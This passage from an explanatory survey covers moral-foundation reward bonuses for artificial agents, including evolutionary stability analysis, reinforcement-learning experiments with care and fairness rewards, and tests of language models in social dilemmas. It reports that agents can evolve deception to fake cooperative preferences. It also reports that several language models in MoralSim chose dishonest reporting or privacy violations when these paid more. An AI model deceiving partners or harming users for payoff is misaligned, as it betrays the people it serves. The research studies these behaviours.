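At κ = 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 it considers only the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it cooperates with defectors once κ passes 1/3 and with cooperators once κ passes 1/2. The altruist also has a lower threshold for cooperating with defectors than with cooperators.

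These translations into x and y hold for a single encounter, where only the difference between the agent's two options matters, but they can be slightly inaccurate in a repeated game. The full altruistic formula gives an agent 1 + w for mutual defection, while the care bonus gives it 1, so permanent defection is a milder threat under the full formula. With w at 0.2, the threat sustains cooperation if the discount factor γ is at least 0.37 under the full formula and at least 0.35 under the bonus.

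### Which bonuses survive

A foundation is evolutionarily stable in a game if a population of agents that hold it always earns at least as much material payoff as any small group of newcomers with different preferences. Avataneo and colleagues take this definition from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. They assume that each agent sees its partner's preferences before acting. The pair then plays a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could increase its payoff, including bonuses, by changing only its own action.

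In the prisoner's dilemma, every foundation except authority can be stable, but only if x exactly equals the temptation to defect, which here is 5 − 3 = 2. Care and sanctity also need y to be below 1, so a stable caring agent defects against defectors and behaves just like a fair one.

If the bonus x is too large, other agents can exploit fair agents and spread. Suppose x is 2.5, y is 0, and a newcomer joins a population of fair agents. The newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes and cooperates nine times out of ten. A fair agent expects 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 from cooperating with it and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. The newcomer then earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, while fair agents earn only 3 from one another, so the newcomer's kind spreads. If x is exactly 2, the fair agent expects 4.5 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so it defects and the newcomer earns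 0.1.

If x is below 2, the residents defect on one another and earn 1 each. Newcomers who recognise their own kind can then use what economists call the secret handshake, defecting on the residents but cooperating with one another to earn 3 each.

Setting x to exactly 2 is awkward for an engineer because the agent then gets 5 from a cooperator whether it cooperates or defects, so reinforcement learning would give it no reason to prefer cooperation. The model gets cooperation by assuming that indifferent residents settle on it. A small error in estimating the payoffs can also make the bonus too small to prevent defection. If lone defection really yields 5.5, x has to be 2.5.

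If defecting against a cooperator pays 10, no bonus is stable. Two players who each cooperate with probability 2/3 then average 3.67, more than the 3 they get from always cooperating, and evolution does not settle on any preference in such games. A large enough weight on care can still make a single agent cooperate at this payoff, but a population of such agents would not last.

### Moral overdrive

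Some foundations remain stable no matter how large the bonus grows. Avataneo and colleagues call this moral overdrive, because the moral term outweighs the material payoffs and alone determines the decision. Each of the five foundations can go into overdrive in at least one game, but the researchers prove that a foundation in overdrive never improves on the best result that ordinary selfish play could reach in the same game.

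In the model, only the prisoner's dilemma and the hawk-dove game allow such an improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, doubling the bonus from 2 to 4 lets in the newcomer who cooperates nine times out of ten. In the hawk-dove game, each player wants to push ahead if the other yields and to yield if the other pushes. The stable x is again an exact number there, so multiplying it by anything above 1 removes the stability.

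This counts against giving a robot an overriding moral reward in an open population, but it applies less to games where the difficulty is coordination. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. If both keep right, they get 3 each, and if both keep left, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they block each other, and the one keeping right gets 0 while the other gets 1. Keeping right is already an equilibrium for selfish robots, so by the model's definition there is nothing to improve. But selfish robots could be stuck keeping left, since neither gains by switching alone. An overwhelming sanctity bonus for keeping right would be stable and would move them from 2 to 3 each, which a designer would count as a gain.

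### How many foundations a designer needs

The corridor also shows why it takes more than one game to tell the foundations apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, care leads to the same action as sanctity, and fairness to the same action as loyalty. In the corridor, care matches fairness and sanctity matches loyalty. When a robot meets another that keeps left, care and fairness both lead it to move left too, because that is better for the other robot and more equal. Sanctity leads it to stay right, because right is best if every robot does it. Loyalty also leads it to stay right, but to punish the robot that went left. Avataneo and colleagues prove that for any two of the five foundations, some game has stable behaviour that one can produce and the other cannot.

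They also prove that the five together generate nearly every stable preference in nearly every two-action game. This is less surprising given how few kinds there are. In almost all games that have any stable preferences, each one rewards either cooperating regardless of what the other player does or matching the other player's action. The five can't generate every conceivable preference. In some games, for example, none of them produces an agent that always wants to do the opposite of its partner, but such preferences aren't stable in those games.

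There are only two patterns, so two foundations are enough to cover them. Fairness and sanctity cover both, as do care and loyalty, and any larger set that covers both must contain one of these pairs, neither of which includes authority. Fairness produces the matching pattern, and sanctity produces the unconditional one. With care and loyalty, which foundation produces which pattern depends on the game, and the two switch between the prisoner's dilemma and the corridor.

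Each pair contains one individualizing and one binding foundation, which Avataneo and colleagues say is arguably consistent with the view that morality has two underlying dimensions. The support is weak, because Atari and colleagues found the split between individualizing and binding foundations in few places outside the United States.

A designer could use even fewer principles. Avataneo and colleagues imagine someone who can teach children a moral principle for each kind of game. This person wants to teach as few principles as possible, and none that would put the children at a disadvantage later. They call the result a minimal moral code and show that it needs only one principle, which must be either fairness or loyalty.

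The hawk-dove game rules out care, sanctity and authority. Suppose two robots reach a doorway together. If both yield, they get 3 each. If one pushes through while the other yields, the pusher gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both push, they collide and get 0. Care and sanctity reward yielding to a robot that pushes, so robots that push do well against them. Authority rewards pushing even when the other robot yields, so two robots with this objective never both yield. Under fairness or loyalty, a robot can yield to those that yield and push back against those that push, as long as y is above 1. When it pushes back, it collides and gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by yielding. The owner of a hospital's delivery robots may not want them to collide deliberately, even if the threat of collision is what makes other robots yield.

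The fairness and loyalty rules add bonuses to the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the hawk-dove game, although Avataneo and colleagues describe the choice between them as one between a purely liberal and a purely conservative code. These two games are the only ones in the model where morality can improve on selfish play, so a designer who chose loyalty over fairness would get the same robot in the games where the choice could matter most.

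The single-principle result is also less certain for games with more than two actions. For these, Avataneo and colleagues define only care and loyalty, and they consider only games with an orderly pattern of conflict. They still find that overdrive never improves on selfish play, but they show only that a minimal code uses care, loyalty or both. They believe loyalty alone would be enough but could not prove it.

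### What the formulas leave out

This model defines loyalty without reference to group membership. Avataneo and colleagues acknowledge that a more natural definition would be kindness to insiders and spite towards outsiders. They defend their version as good loyalty, which ends when the other party behaves badly, and point out that nobody calls an employee disloyal for reporting an employer's crimes. This is a reasonable view of what loyalty should be, but the loyalty foundation in psychology concerns groups such as teams and nations. An agent with this bonus would treat a teammate and a stranger identically if they made the same move. Researchers who simulate in-group preference have to add group membership separately.

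Authority fits even worse. The formula captures the wish to be ahead of others, based on the argument that high rank once brought first access to food and mates. It leaves out respect for those of higher rank, which Avataneo and colleagues also acknowledge. A designer who installed this bonus to make a robot defer to its supervisor would get one that competes with the supervisor.

Sanctity is encoded as selflessness. The argument is that disgust originally protected the community from disease spread by people who disposed of waste carelessly, and that the idea later widened until a saint meant someone entirely selfless. Avataneo and colleagues note that some anthropologists think many purity rules are accidents of culture with no social benefit. A robot with the sanctity bonus would pick up litter even when this lowered its own payoff, but the bonus would not discourage it from flying a flag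 upside down.

The fairness rule captures its foundation better than the other four rules capture theirs, but it covers only fairness as equality. It compares payoffs without tracking who contributed what, so fairness as proportionality would need a different formula.

Avataneo and colleagues also test the theory against the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. In their model of a large market, no single trader can affect anyone else, so care doesn't change what traders do, and even an extreme sanctity bonus doesn't harm its holder. They therefore predict more sanctity and less care in market-oriented countries, and they find both. But they measure sanctity with an index of how much people prioritize goals like democracy and free speech over low prices and law and order. This index has little to do with purity or disgust, and richer countries may differ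 from poorer ones on it for many other reasons.

### When agents cannot see one another's preferences

Stable cooperation in this model depends on agents seeing each other's preferences. A fair agent cooperates with another fair agent because it knows the other is fair. There is some evidence that people can judge each other in this way. In experiments that Avataneo and colleagues cite, strangers who talked for as little as ten minutes became substantially better at predicting who would defect, and viewers could pick out altruists from videos of people telling Little Red Riding Hood. Robots, however, have no involuntary facial expressions, and their manufacturers control the signals they give. A manufacturer could publish the reward function instead, but two agents trained on the same reward can behave differently.

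Avataneo and colleagues found that when preferences are usually but not always visible, their stability depends on whether two agents always see each other at the same time. If each agent sees its partner with a probability just below 1, whether or not the partner sees it, no preference is stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent with x at 2 is indifferent about cooperating with a cooperator, so when it can't see its partner, any chance of meeting a defector makes it defect. An agent that does see its partner also defects, because the partner might not see it and would then defect.

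The residents then earn 1 each, and newcomers with a secret handshake can invade. If visibility is 90%, two newcomers who cooperate whenever they recognise each other average

0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × (0 + 5) + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89

The three terms cover the cases where both recognise the other, only one does, and neither does. Universal defection is therefore unstable too.

If instead either both agents see each other or neither does, stable cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma. Residents cooperate when they can see each other and defect when they can't, which gives them an average payoff of 2.8 at 90% visibility. This suggests that designers should ensure that either both robots disclose their objectives before dealing with each other or neither does.

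Under perfect visibility, fairness and loyalty are the only foundations that are stable in the hawk-dove game, so a minimal moral code needs one of them. Under either kind of partial visibility, no preference is stable in that game, so it no longer favors those two. Any foundation except authority can then serve as the whole code when visibility is mutual, and any of the five can when it is not. The case for building a robot on fairness or loyalty alone therefore depends on perfect visibility.

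The results are less clear-cut when agents are less able to see each other's preferences. Earlier economists had shown that evolution favours plain self-interest if preferences are completely hidden and agents meet at random. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is stable when preferences are completely hidden, but newcomers can upset it if there is any chance of preferences being seen. In that game, when preferences are almost completely hidden, no outcome in which each player sticks to one action is stable.

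Agents can also fake their preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models agents that can evolve the ability to deceive, at a cost. For games where players can punish each other, it finds that an efficient outcome such as mutual cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the cost of the ability divided by its chance of fooling a naive opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain is 2. A disguise that costs 1.5 and works half the time has an effective cost of 3, so cooperation holds, but if the cost drops to 0.5, the effective cost is 1 and cooperation fails. Cooperation would also fail if software could imitate a cooperative agent's messages for almost nothing, unless something such as an audit raised the cost of imitation.

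Morality can survive even when agents' preferences are completely hidden, if agents tend to meet their own kind. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency by how much more likely an agent is to meet a given type if it belongs to that type itself. They find that, with hidden preferences, evolution selects a degree of morality equal to this index. Suppose the index is 0.6. A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector 60% of the time and earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 on average, less than the cooperators' 3. Defectors fail in this game whenever the index is above 0.5. The morality that survives is *homo moralis*, which corresponds to sanctity, a foundation that the minimal code of Avataneo and colleagues leaves out. Later economists have criticised the result, partly because it weakens if the tendency to meet one's own kind can itself evolve.

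When agents choose their partners and preferences are hidden, group loyalty seems to have an advantage. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), the only preferences that keep their advantage under incomplete information combine efficiency with parochialism, a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's group. But *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports a small simulation with language-model agents in which those that cooperated with everyone survived in all four runs where moral types were hidden. Four runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that unconditional cooperators can survive when preferences are hidden if the environment is richer than a two-action game.

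### Stability as a reason for a designer

Avataneo and colleagues intend their definition of evolutionary stability to cover learning and imitation as well as genes, so it can apply to robots even though they don't have offspring. If companies copy whichever trading agent earned most last month, or an agent keeps adjusting its own objective towards whatever earns more, material success determines which objectives spread, much as in the model. An agent with an unstable objective would then lose money to others until its owner replaced it.

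How much stability matters depends on who controls the agents. If one company owns every robot in a warehouse, no newcomers can get in, and the company can set x at 100 and have its robots cooperate every time. On a public road or in an online market, anyone can introduce an agent built to take advantage of cooperative ones, so an unstable objective is risky. Even a stable objective may still fail there if a rival replaces a third of the agents at once, because the definition of stability covers only small groups of newcomers.

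A principle's stability is also not evidence that it is good. According to Avataneo and colleagues, a principle is stable because "it is not a liability in the competition against mutants", and a stable principle may not benefit society. Authority is stable in coordination games such as the corridor, though it rewards getting ahead of others. They also judge improvements in social fitness only by the players' payoffs. If the pricing agents of two rival shops stop undercutting each other, the shops have solved their prisoner's dilemma. This would count as a moral improvement in the model because the customers who pay the higher prices are not players in the game.

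## Training experiments with rewards for helping and for fair shares

Avataneo and colleagues worked out mathematically what agents with a moral bonus would do. But when agents learn by trial and error, a reward for helping has no effect until an agent happens to help. Several research groups have trained agents with care-like or fairness-like rewards. These rewards often produce more cooperation, but selfish agents can usually exploit it, and one or two agents may end up doing all the work that brings no direct reward. Most of the reward formulas come from economics or moral philosophy, so they match the care and fairness foundations only roughly.

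### Three games that need cooperation

Three small games recur in these experiments.

| Game | How an agent earns points | What cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 point for each apple it eats | Some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing; if nobody does, apples stop growing |
| Harvest | 1 point for each apple it eats | Agents leave some apples uneaten, because apples regrow only near other apples |
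| Escape Room | 10 points for leaving through an open door | Enough agents pull a lever at the same moment, which costs each of them 1 point |

Agents that learn only from their own reward do badly in all three. They rarely clean the river, they strip the orchard, and they never learn to pull the lever.

### Rewards that count other agents' gains

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested the simple care reward in groups. An average takes the place of the single partner's payoff, so each agent maximises

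own reward + α × average recent earnings of the other agents

where α is the weight on care. In Escape Room with five agents, three have to pull the lever. Suppose two are pulling and two are waiting at the door. If the fifth agent pulls too, it loses 1 point and the other four get 10, 10, −1 and −1, an average of 4.5. If it does nothing, the door stays shut and the other four average −0.5. Counting only that moment, pulling is worth −1 + 4.5α and doing nothing is worth −0.5α, so any α above 0.2 is enough. In the experiment, groups of selfish agents earned slightly less than nothing, while groups with α at 1 earned 17 points per episode, the most that five agents can get.

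Care also raised production in Clean Up, from 248 apples per episode to 1,530. But the poorest of the five agents earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The reward doesn't discourage this, because it depends on the average for the other agents, which stays the same when an apple moves from one of them to another. In Harvest, with seven agents, the same kind of reward raised the total from 211 points to 657, and one agent took about 560 of the 657. A designer who wants a team of caring robots could therefore get a productive team in which some robots, or their owners, earn nothing for the work they do.

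### Artificial guilt

A care-like reward can also subtract points for harm. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set the size of that penalty from human data instead of by hand. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, for themselves or for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness every few rounds. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness when the partner did badly because of the participant's choice instead of the partner's own. They estimated this drop at 1.118.

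They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery. An agent that gambles on behalf of both receives, up to a scaling constant,

own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose a lottery pays 24 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 14. Half the time the partner gets 4, a shortfall of 10, so the expected penalty is 5w. A selfish agent takes the safe payoff only if it is above 14. That threshold falls to 9 when w is 1, and to about 8.4 when w is 1.118.

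| Weight w | Origin of the weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish comparison | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | Researchers' choice | 15.0% |
| 1 | Researchers' choice | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | Human data | 45.9% |
| – | Human participants | 48.4% |

The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to the human rate. This is good evidence that a penalty for a partner's losses makes agents more cautious, but very weak evidence that people's guilt has the size Mehta and Shah gave it. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt or even with pleasure at a partner's bad luck. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition with a single random seed, so chance could account for the gap between 39.8% and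 45.9%.

The 1.118 is also in different units from w. It measures points on a happiness scale per bad outcome, while w is the points of reward agents lose per point of shortfall, so the two need not be equal. The paper describes the penalty as neurally grounded, but the calculation uses only the participants' choices, outcomes and ratings, not their brain scans.

The penalty also isn't quite the same as care. An agent with w = 1.118 takes a safe payoff of 9 over a lottery that averages 14, even though many partners would want it to gamble.

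### Inequity aversion as a learning signal

Fairness needs a different formula, because it depends on how one agent's share compares with another's. Suppose two robots deliver 6 and 2 parcels and share 8 points. Equality gives them 4 points each, and proportionality gives them 6 and 2. The inequity-averse utility of Fehr and Schmidt measures departures from equality:

utility = own reward − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

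With several other agents, the two amounts are averages over all of them. In this example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Under the proportional split, the robot with 2 points is 4 behind, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The robot with 6 points is 4 ahead, so its utility is 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 5. Under the equal split, each robot has a utility of 4.

The robot that delivered more therefore still prefers the unequal split, since 5 is more than 4. It would prefer equality only if β were above 0.5, so an agent can be inequity-averse by this definition and still prefer the larger share.

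Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this formula into a reward for learning agents. The main obstacle was timing. One agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later, so comparing their rewards at a single moment would find inequity everywhere. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade instead. At each step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed factor and its new reward is added:

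new total = γλ × old total + new reward

Here γ is the usual discount factor and λ, also between 0 and 1, helps set how quickly past rewards lose weight. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Every agent could see everyone's total.

Groups of five agents trained with only one of the two penalties at a time, either the penalty for being ahead, which works like guilt, or the penalty for being behind, which works like envy. Agents could also fine one another with a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

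Guilt worked best in Clean Up, where two of the five agents learned to clean large amounts of waste while the rest harvested. An agent with more apples than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for the others to eat. Envy didn't help there, since fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive.

In Harvest, envy worked best, and one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined others that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. Guilt gave only a small improvement, because the guilt penalty varied with the exact arrangement of apples and was too noisy for agents to learn restraint from it.

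Hughes and colleagues also tested why the penalties worked. When they delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. Overharvesting brings in apples immediately but does its damage much later, which makes the connection hard to learn. Agents learn sooner not to overharvest when the penalty arrives together with the extra apples.

Both penalties had drawbacks. The envious agents lost a huge share of their collective reward to fines. The guilty agents lost nothing to fines but were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only when most of the group was prone to guilt. In a separate two-player game, one player started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button to remove the richer one's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing. Rewarding equality generally carries this risk, because an agent can close a gap by making someone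 else poorer.

### Altruism and fairness in one reward

If care leaves some agents with nothing and inequity aversion can be wasteful, an obvious idea is to combine them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did this with a formula that economists use for combining goods:

utility = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

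Here α is the weight on the agent's own return. With ρ at 1, the utility is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, the utility favors balanced returns more strongly. The inputs are each agent's discounted future rewards, so an agent that cleans gets credit for apples that have not grown yet.

For Clean Up, Wei and colleagues tried a range of values and chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, each of the two parcel robots gets a utility of 4 from the equal split, 2.9 from having 6 points while the other has 2, and 4.4 from having 2 while the other has 6, so each prefers the smaller share. The fairness term makes the agent less willing to give everything away, but at these settings altruism still outweighs it.

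They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Clean Up in which each attempt to clean had a 50% chance of failing.

| Reward | Group reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

In every run where the pair maximised their average reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate. Varying α and ρ separately showed that more weight on the other agent's return led to more cleaning, while lowering ρ divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly but left the total amount of cleaning about the same. Putting nearly all the weight on the other agent's return made both the work and the rewards very unequal again.

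The combined reward also scored highest in Harvest, at 0.72 against 0.43 to 0.58 for the others, but each method had only one random seed. Inequity aversion did worse than selfishness there, the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found. Their experiments used five agents, while Wei and colleagues used two, so the ranking of these rewards may depend on group size.

### Fairness without sight of others' rewards

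All these social rewards require each agent to know the others' rewards, which is easy in a simulation but unrealistic elsewhere. Rival car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to let their vehicles report how well each trip is going. Mohamed and colleagues therefore used a method they call self-reference, in which each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that prediction to what it sees the others do. An agent that has learned from eating apples that they are worth 1 point credits another agent with 1 point when it sees that agent eat one.

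Some versions added a look-ahead, an estimate of what the other agent is about to earn from its current position. Without it, an inequity-averse agent overestimates the gap between an agent that has just eaten and one that is cleaning, because the cleaner may soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether. The table shows the results for five agents in Clean Up, averaged over eight runs.

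| Reward | Apples per episode | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Care, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Care, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The last group shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and produced only 12% less than the most productive group. The agents with estimated rewards differed from those with true rewards in other ways too, so these results don't show that agents are fairer when they know less. The agents with true rewards in the table didn't have the look-ahead, which roughly doubled production for the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards. The care agents with estimated rewards also used the estimates to adjust how strongly each action was reinforced, instead of adding them to the reward.

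The look-ahead helps only when agents see the whole map. When agents could see only their surroundings, the inequity-averse ones stopped cooperating because they reacted to reward gaps that didn't exist. In Harvest, inequity aversion with true rewards ended at −1,935 points, a total agents can reach only by fining one another.

The agents in Clean Up divided apples equally by number, without accounting for how much each agent valued them. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version in which two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 points instead of 1. Under every reward tested, all five agents still ate about the same number of apples, so those two ended with about twice the return of the others. Whether that is fair depends on whether a robot should equalise goods or how much people benefit from them, which someone has to decide before training starts.

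In Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues reduced this imbalance by having agents keep a record of their past rewards and value their own gains less when they had been ahead. The poorest agent's average reward rose from −1 to 1.3, but the group's total reward fell by about a quarter.

Results like these depend heavily on how the researchers set the weights. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for five-agent Clean Up alone, and a setting that worked for one group size in Escape Room often failed at another. As a control, they also trained agents whose own reward they rescaled without adding a term for anyone else. In Harvest, the poorest agent in these groups did better than the poorest agent under any other method. A fair outcome in Harvest is therefore not evidence that the agents prefer fairness.

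The philosopher John Rawls proposed an alternative to both equal shares and adding everything up. He argued that inequality is acceptable only if it benefits those who have least. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) describes agents that follow this idea by giving priority to whoever is worst off. In simulated berry harvesting, societies of such agents were fairer and better off overall than societies without the principle. If one parcel robot could have 5 points and the other 9, instead of 4 each, Rawls's principle would favour the change, because the poorer robot gains a point. But an inequity-averse robot with α at 0.5 would refuse the 5, because its utility would drop from 4 to 3.

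### Proportional reward and the Shapley value

Inequity aversion penalizes the split of 6 and 2 even though that split matches what each robot delivered. When each robot carries its own parcels, rewarding them proportionally only requires counting the parcels each one delivers.

Counting what each agent collects fails to measure its contribution when agents depend on one another. In Clean Up, the cleaner picks no apples, so a rule based on apples picked would give it no reward, although there would be no apples without its work. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead measures how much the team's output rises when each member joins. This increase depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible joining order.

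Suppose one robot cleans and two harvest. Without the cleaner, the harvesters produce nothing. With the cleaner, one harvester produces 6 apples and two produce 10. The cleaner therefore adds nothing if it joins first, 6 apples if it joins second and 10 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so the cleaner's share is the average, 16 ÷ 3, or about 5.3 apples. The harvesters get about 2.3 each. The two parcel robots work independently, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley value again gives 6 and 2.

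This calculation requires the output of every possible subgroup, including ones that have never worked together. Ten robots form 1,024 subgroups (counting the empty one), and thirty form more than a billion, so programmers estimate the value from a sample of arrival orders. The difference reward takes less computation. It gives each agent the team's output minus what the team would have produced without that agent. The cleaner gets 10 and each harvester gets 4. These rewards total 18, more than the 10 apples available, so the method can guide training but can't divide a real payment.

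Engineers mostly use these methods to help a team learn, because an agent learns faster when its reward reflects what it did. A robot that receives its Shapley share may still be entirely selfish, even though it is rewarded in proportion to its contribution.

A designer could build proportionality into each robot's own reward by changing the inequity-averse formula to penalise any gap between what an agent receives and what it contributed. With the same rates as before, the equal split of 4 and 4 would give the robot that delivered 6 parcels a score of 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the other 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The less productive robot would still score higher under the equal split, since the proportional one gives it only 2. The proportional split would score higher for that robot only if the penalty exceeded 1 for each point received beyond its contribution.

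Hughes and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Mohamed and colleagues did not train agents on a preference of this kind, so their results bear on fairness as equality. This gap is significant because Atari and colleagues found that people's support for equality poorly predicts their support for proportionality. Even a good formula would leave open what counts as a contribution. A robot that delivers two parcels up ten flights of stairs may deserve more than one that delivers six on the ground floor.

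### Agents with different moral rewards

In most of these experiments, every agent in a group had the same kind of reward. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) paired agents with different kinds of reward. Each pair played a social dilemma 10,000 times, and each agent knew only what both had done in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

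| Agent | Reward in each round | Result against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Selfish agent exploits it |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Selfish agent exploits it |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | Both defect |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Selfish agent exploits it |
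| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Selfish agent exploits it |

The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another. They also kept cooperating with the selfish agent, which defected against them in all 100 runs. The utilitarian agent did so because cooperating with a defector gives the two players a combined payoff of 5, while defecting gives them 4.

The deontological agent's norm is conditional cooperation. When the other agent has just defected, its reward is 0 whether it cooperates or defects. It lets the selfish agent exploit it, probably because of how the learning program breaks ties. A designer who wanted it to defend itself would have to add a reward for doing so.

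The equality agent protected itself but was less cooperative. Its reward is 1 when the payoffs match and 0.4 when one player exploits the other, so it earns as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. Two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of the runs. Equality agents also exploited the kinder agents in 15 to 20% of runs, which made them worse at achieving equality than the kind agent. Tennant and colleagues found that the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate fully with longer training, so these results partly reflect incomplete training.

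They repeated the experiment in two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, a version of hawk-dove, mutual defection is the worst result for everyone, and even two selfish agents cooperated in 21% of runs. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player does too, but two equality agents still defected together in 48% of runs. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another in both games.

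The experiment tests which agents do well together more than whether a moral reward can overcome temptation. The kind agent's reward doesn't include its own game payoff, so it loses nothing by cooperating. A delivery robot has to complete its deliveries as well as behave decently, and if its reward covered both, designers would again have to decide how large the moral part should be. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, defend explicit moral rewards because people can inspect them, unlike values that a system absorbs from human ratings, but leave open which values to use and who should choose them.

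### From game players to language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a large language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two of their earlier rewards, the deontological and the utilitarian. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn that strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this does little to show the model had learned anything general, because the games were so similar and the training so long. It adds that rewarding only the final move makes it hard to tell how the model reached its decision.

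A designer can also train a model on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish player and a *homo moralis* player would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then uses those answers to train GPT-4o.

The best evidence that such training can carry over comes from *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. The researchers trained a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and it then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which everyone decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, and not after training on two-player games of returning favours. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability. The result partly answers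 the objection in *MoralReason*, but it also suggests that the prisoner's dilemma, the usual choice, may be a poor game for teaching cooperation.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested how nine language models behave without such training, using a simulation called MoralSim. Each model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, either in a neutral version or within a story that made one choice clearly more ethical. The ethical choices were to report earnings honestly to a business partner, to protect users' privacy or to make a cleaning product that didn't harm the environment. In each story, the unethical choice earned more. The models received no instruction to maximise profit or to be ethical.

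| Model | Moral choices, neutral version | Moral choices, with a story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

In the public goods game, these percentages are the average share of its money that a model paid in. The moral story made every model more cooperative, but none acted morally throughout. All of them behaved worse when a low payoff could end the game early, and worse in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Some also changed with the opponent, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became much less cooperative against a player that always defected. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the two models that Backmann and colleagues checked. The percentages describe models of early 2025, and much stronger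 models have since replaced all nine.

Most models were more honest with a business partner than careful with users' privacy, even though privacy violations hurt people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since the other player was a partner in the honesty story and a competitor in the privacy story.

The privacy story also shows a weakness in care-like rewards. Suppose 100 new users arrive each month, each worth 1 unit of profit. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. An agent rewarded for its own profit plus its rival's profit, with the rival's weighted below 1, will still violate privacy when its rival respects it. The users' loss isn't part of either company's profit, so no weight on the rival's profit would make the agent take that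 loss into account.

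## A game-playing agent with separate weights for five foundations

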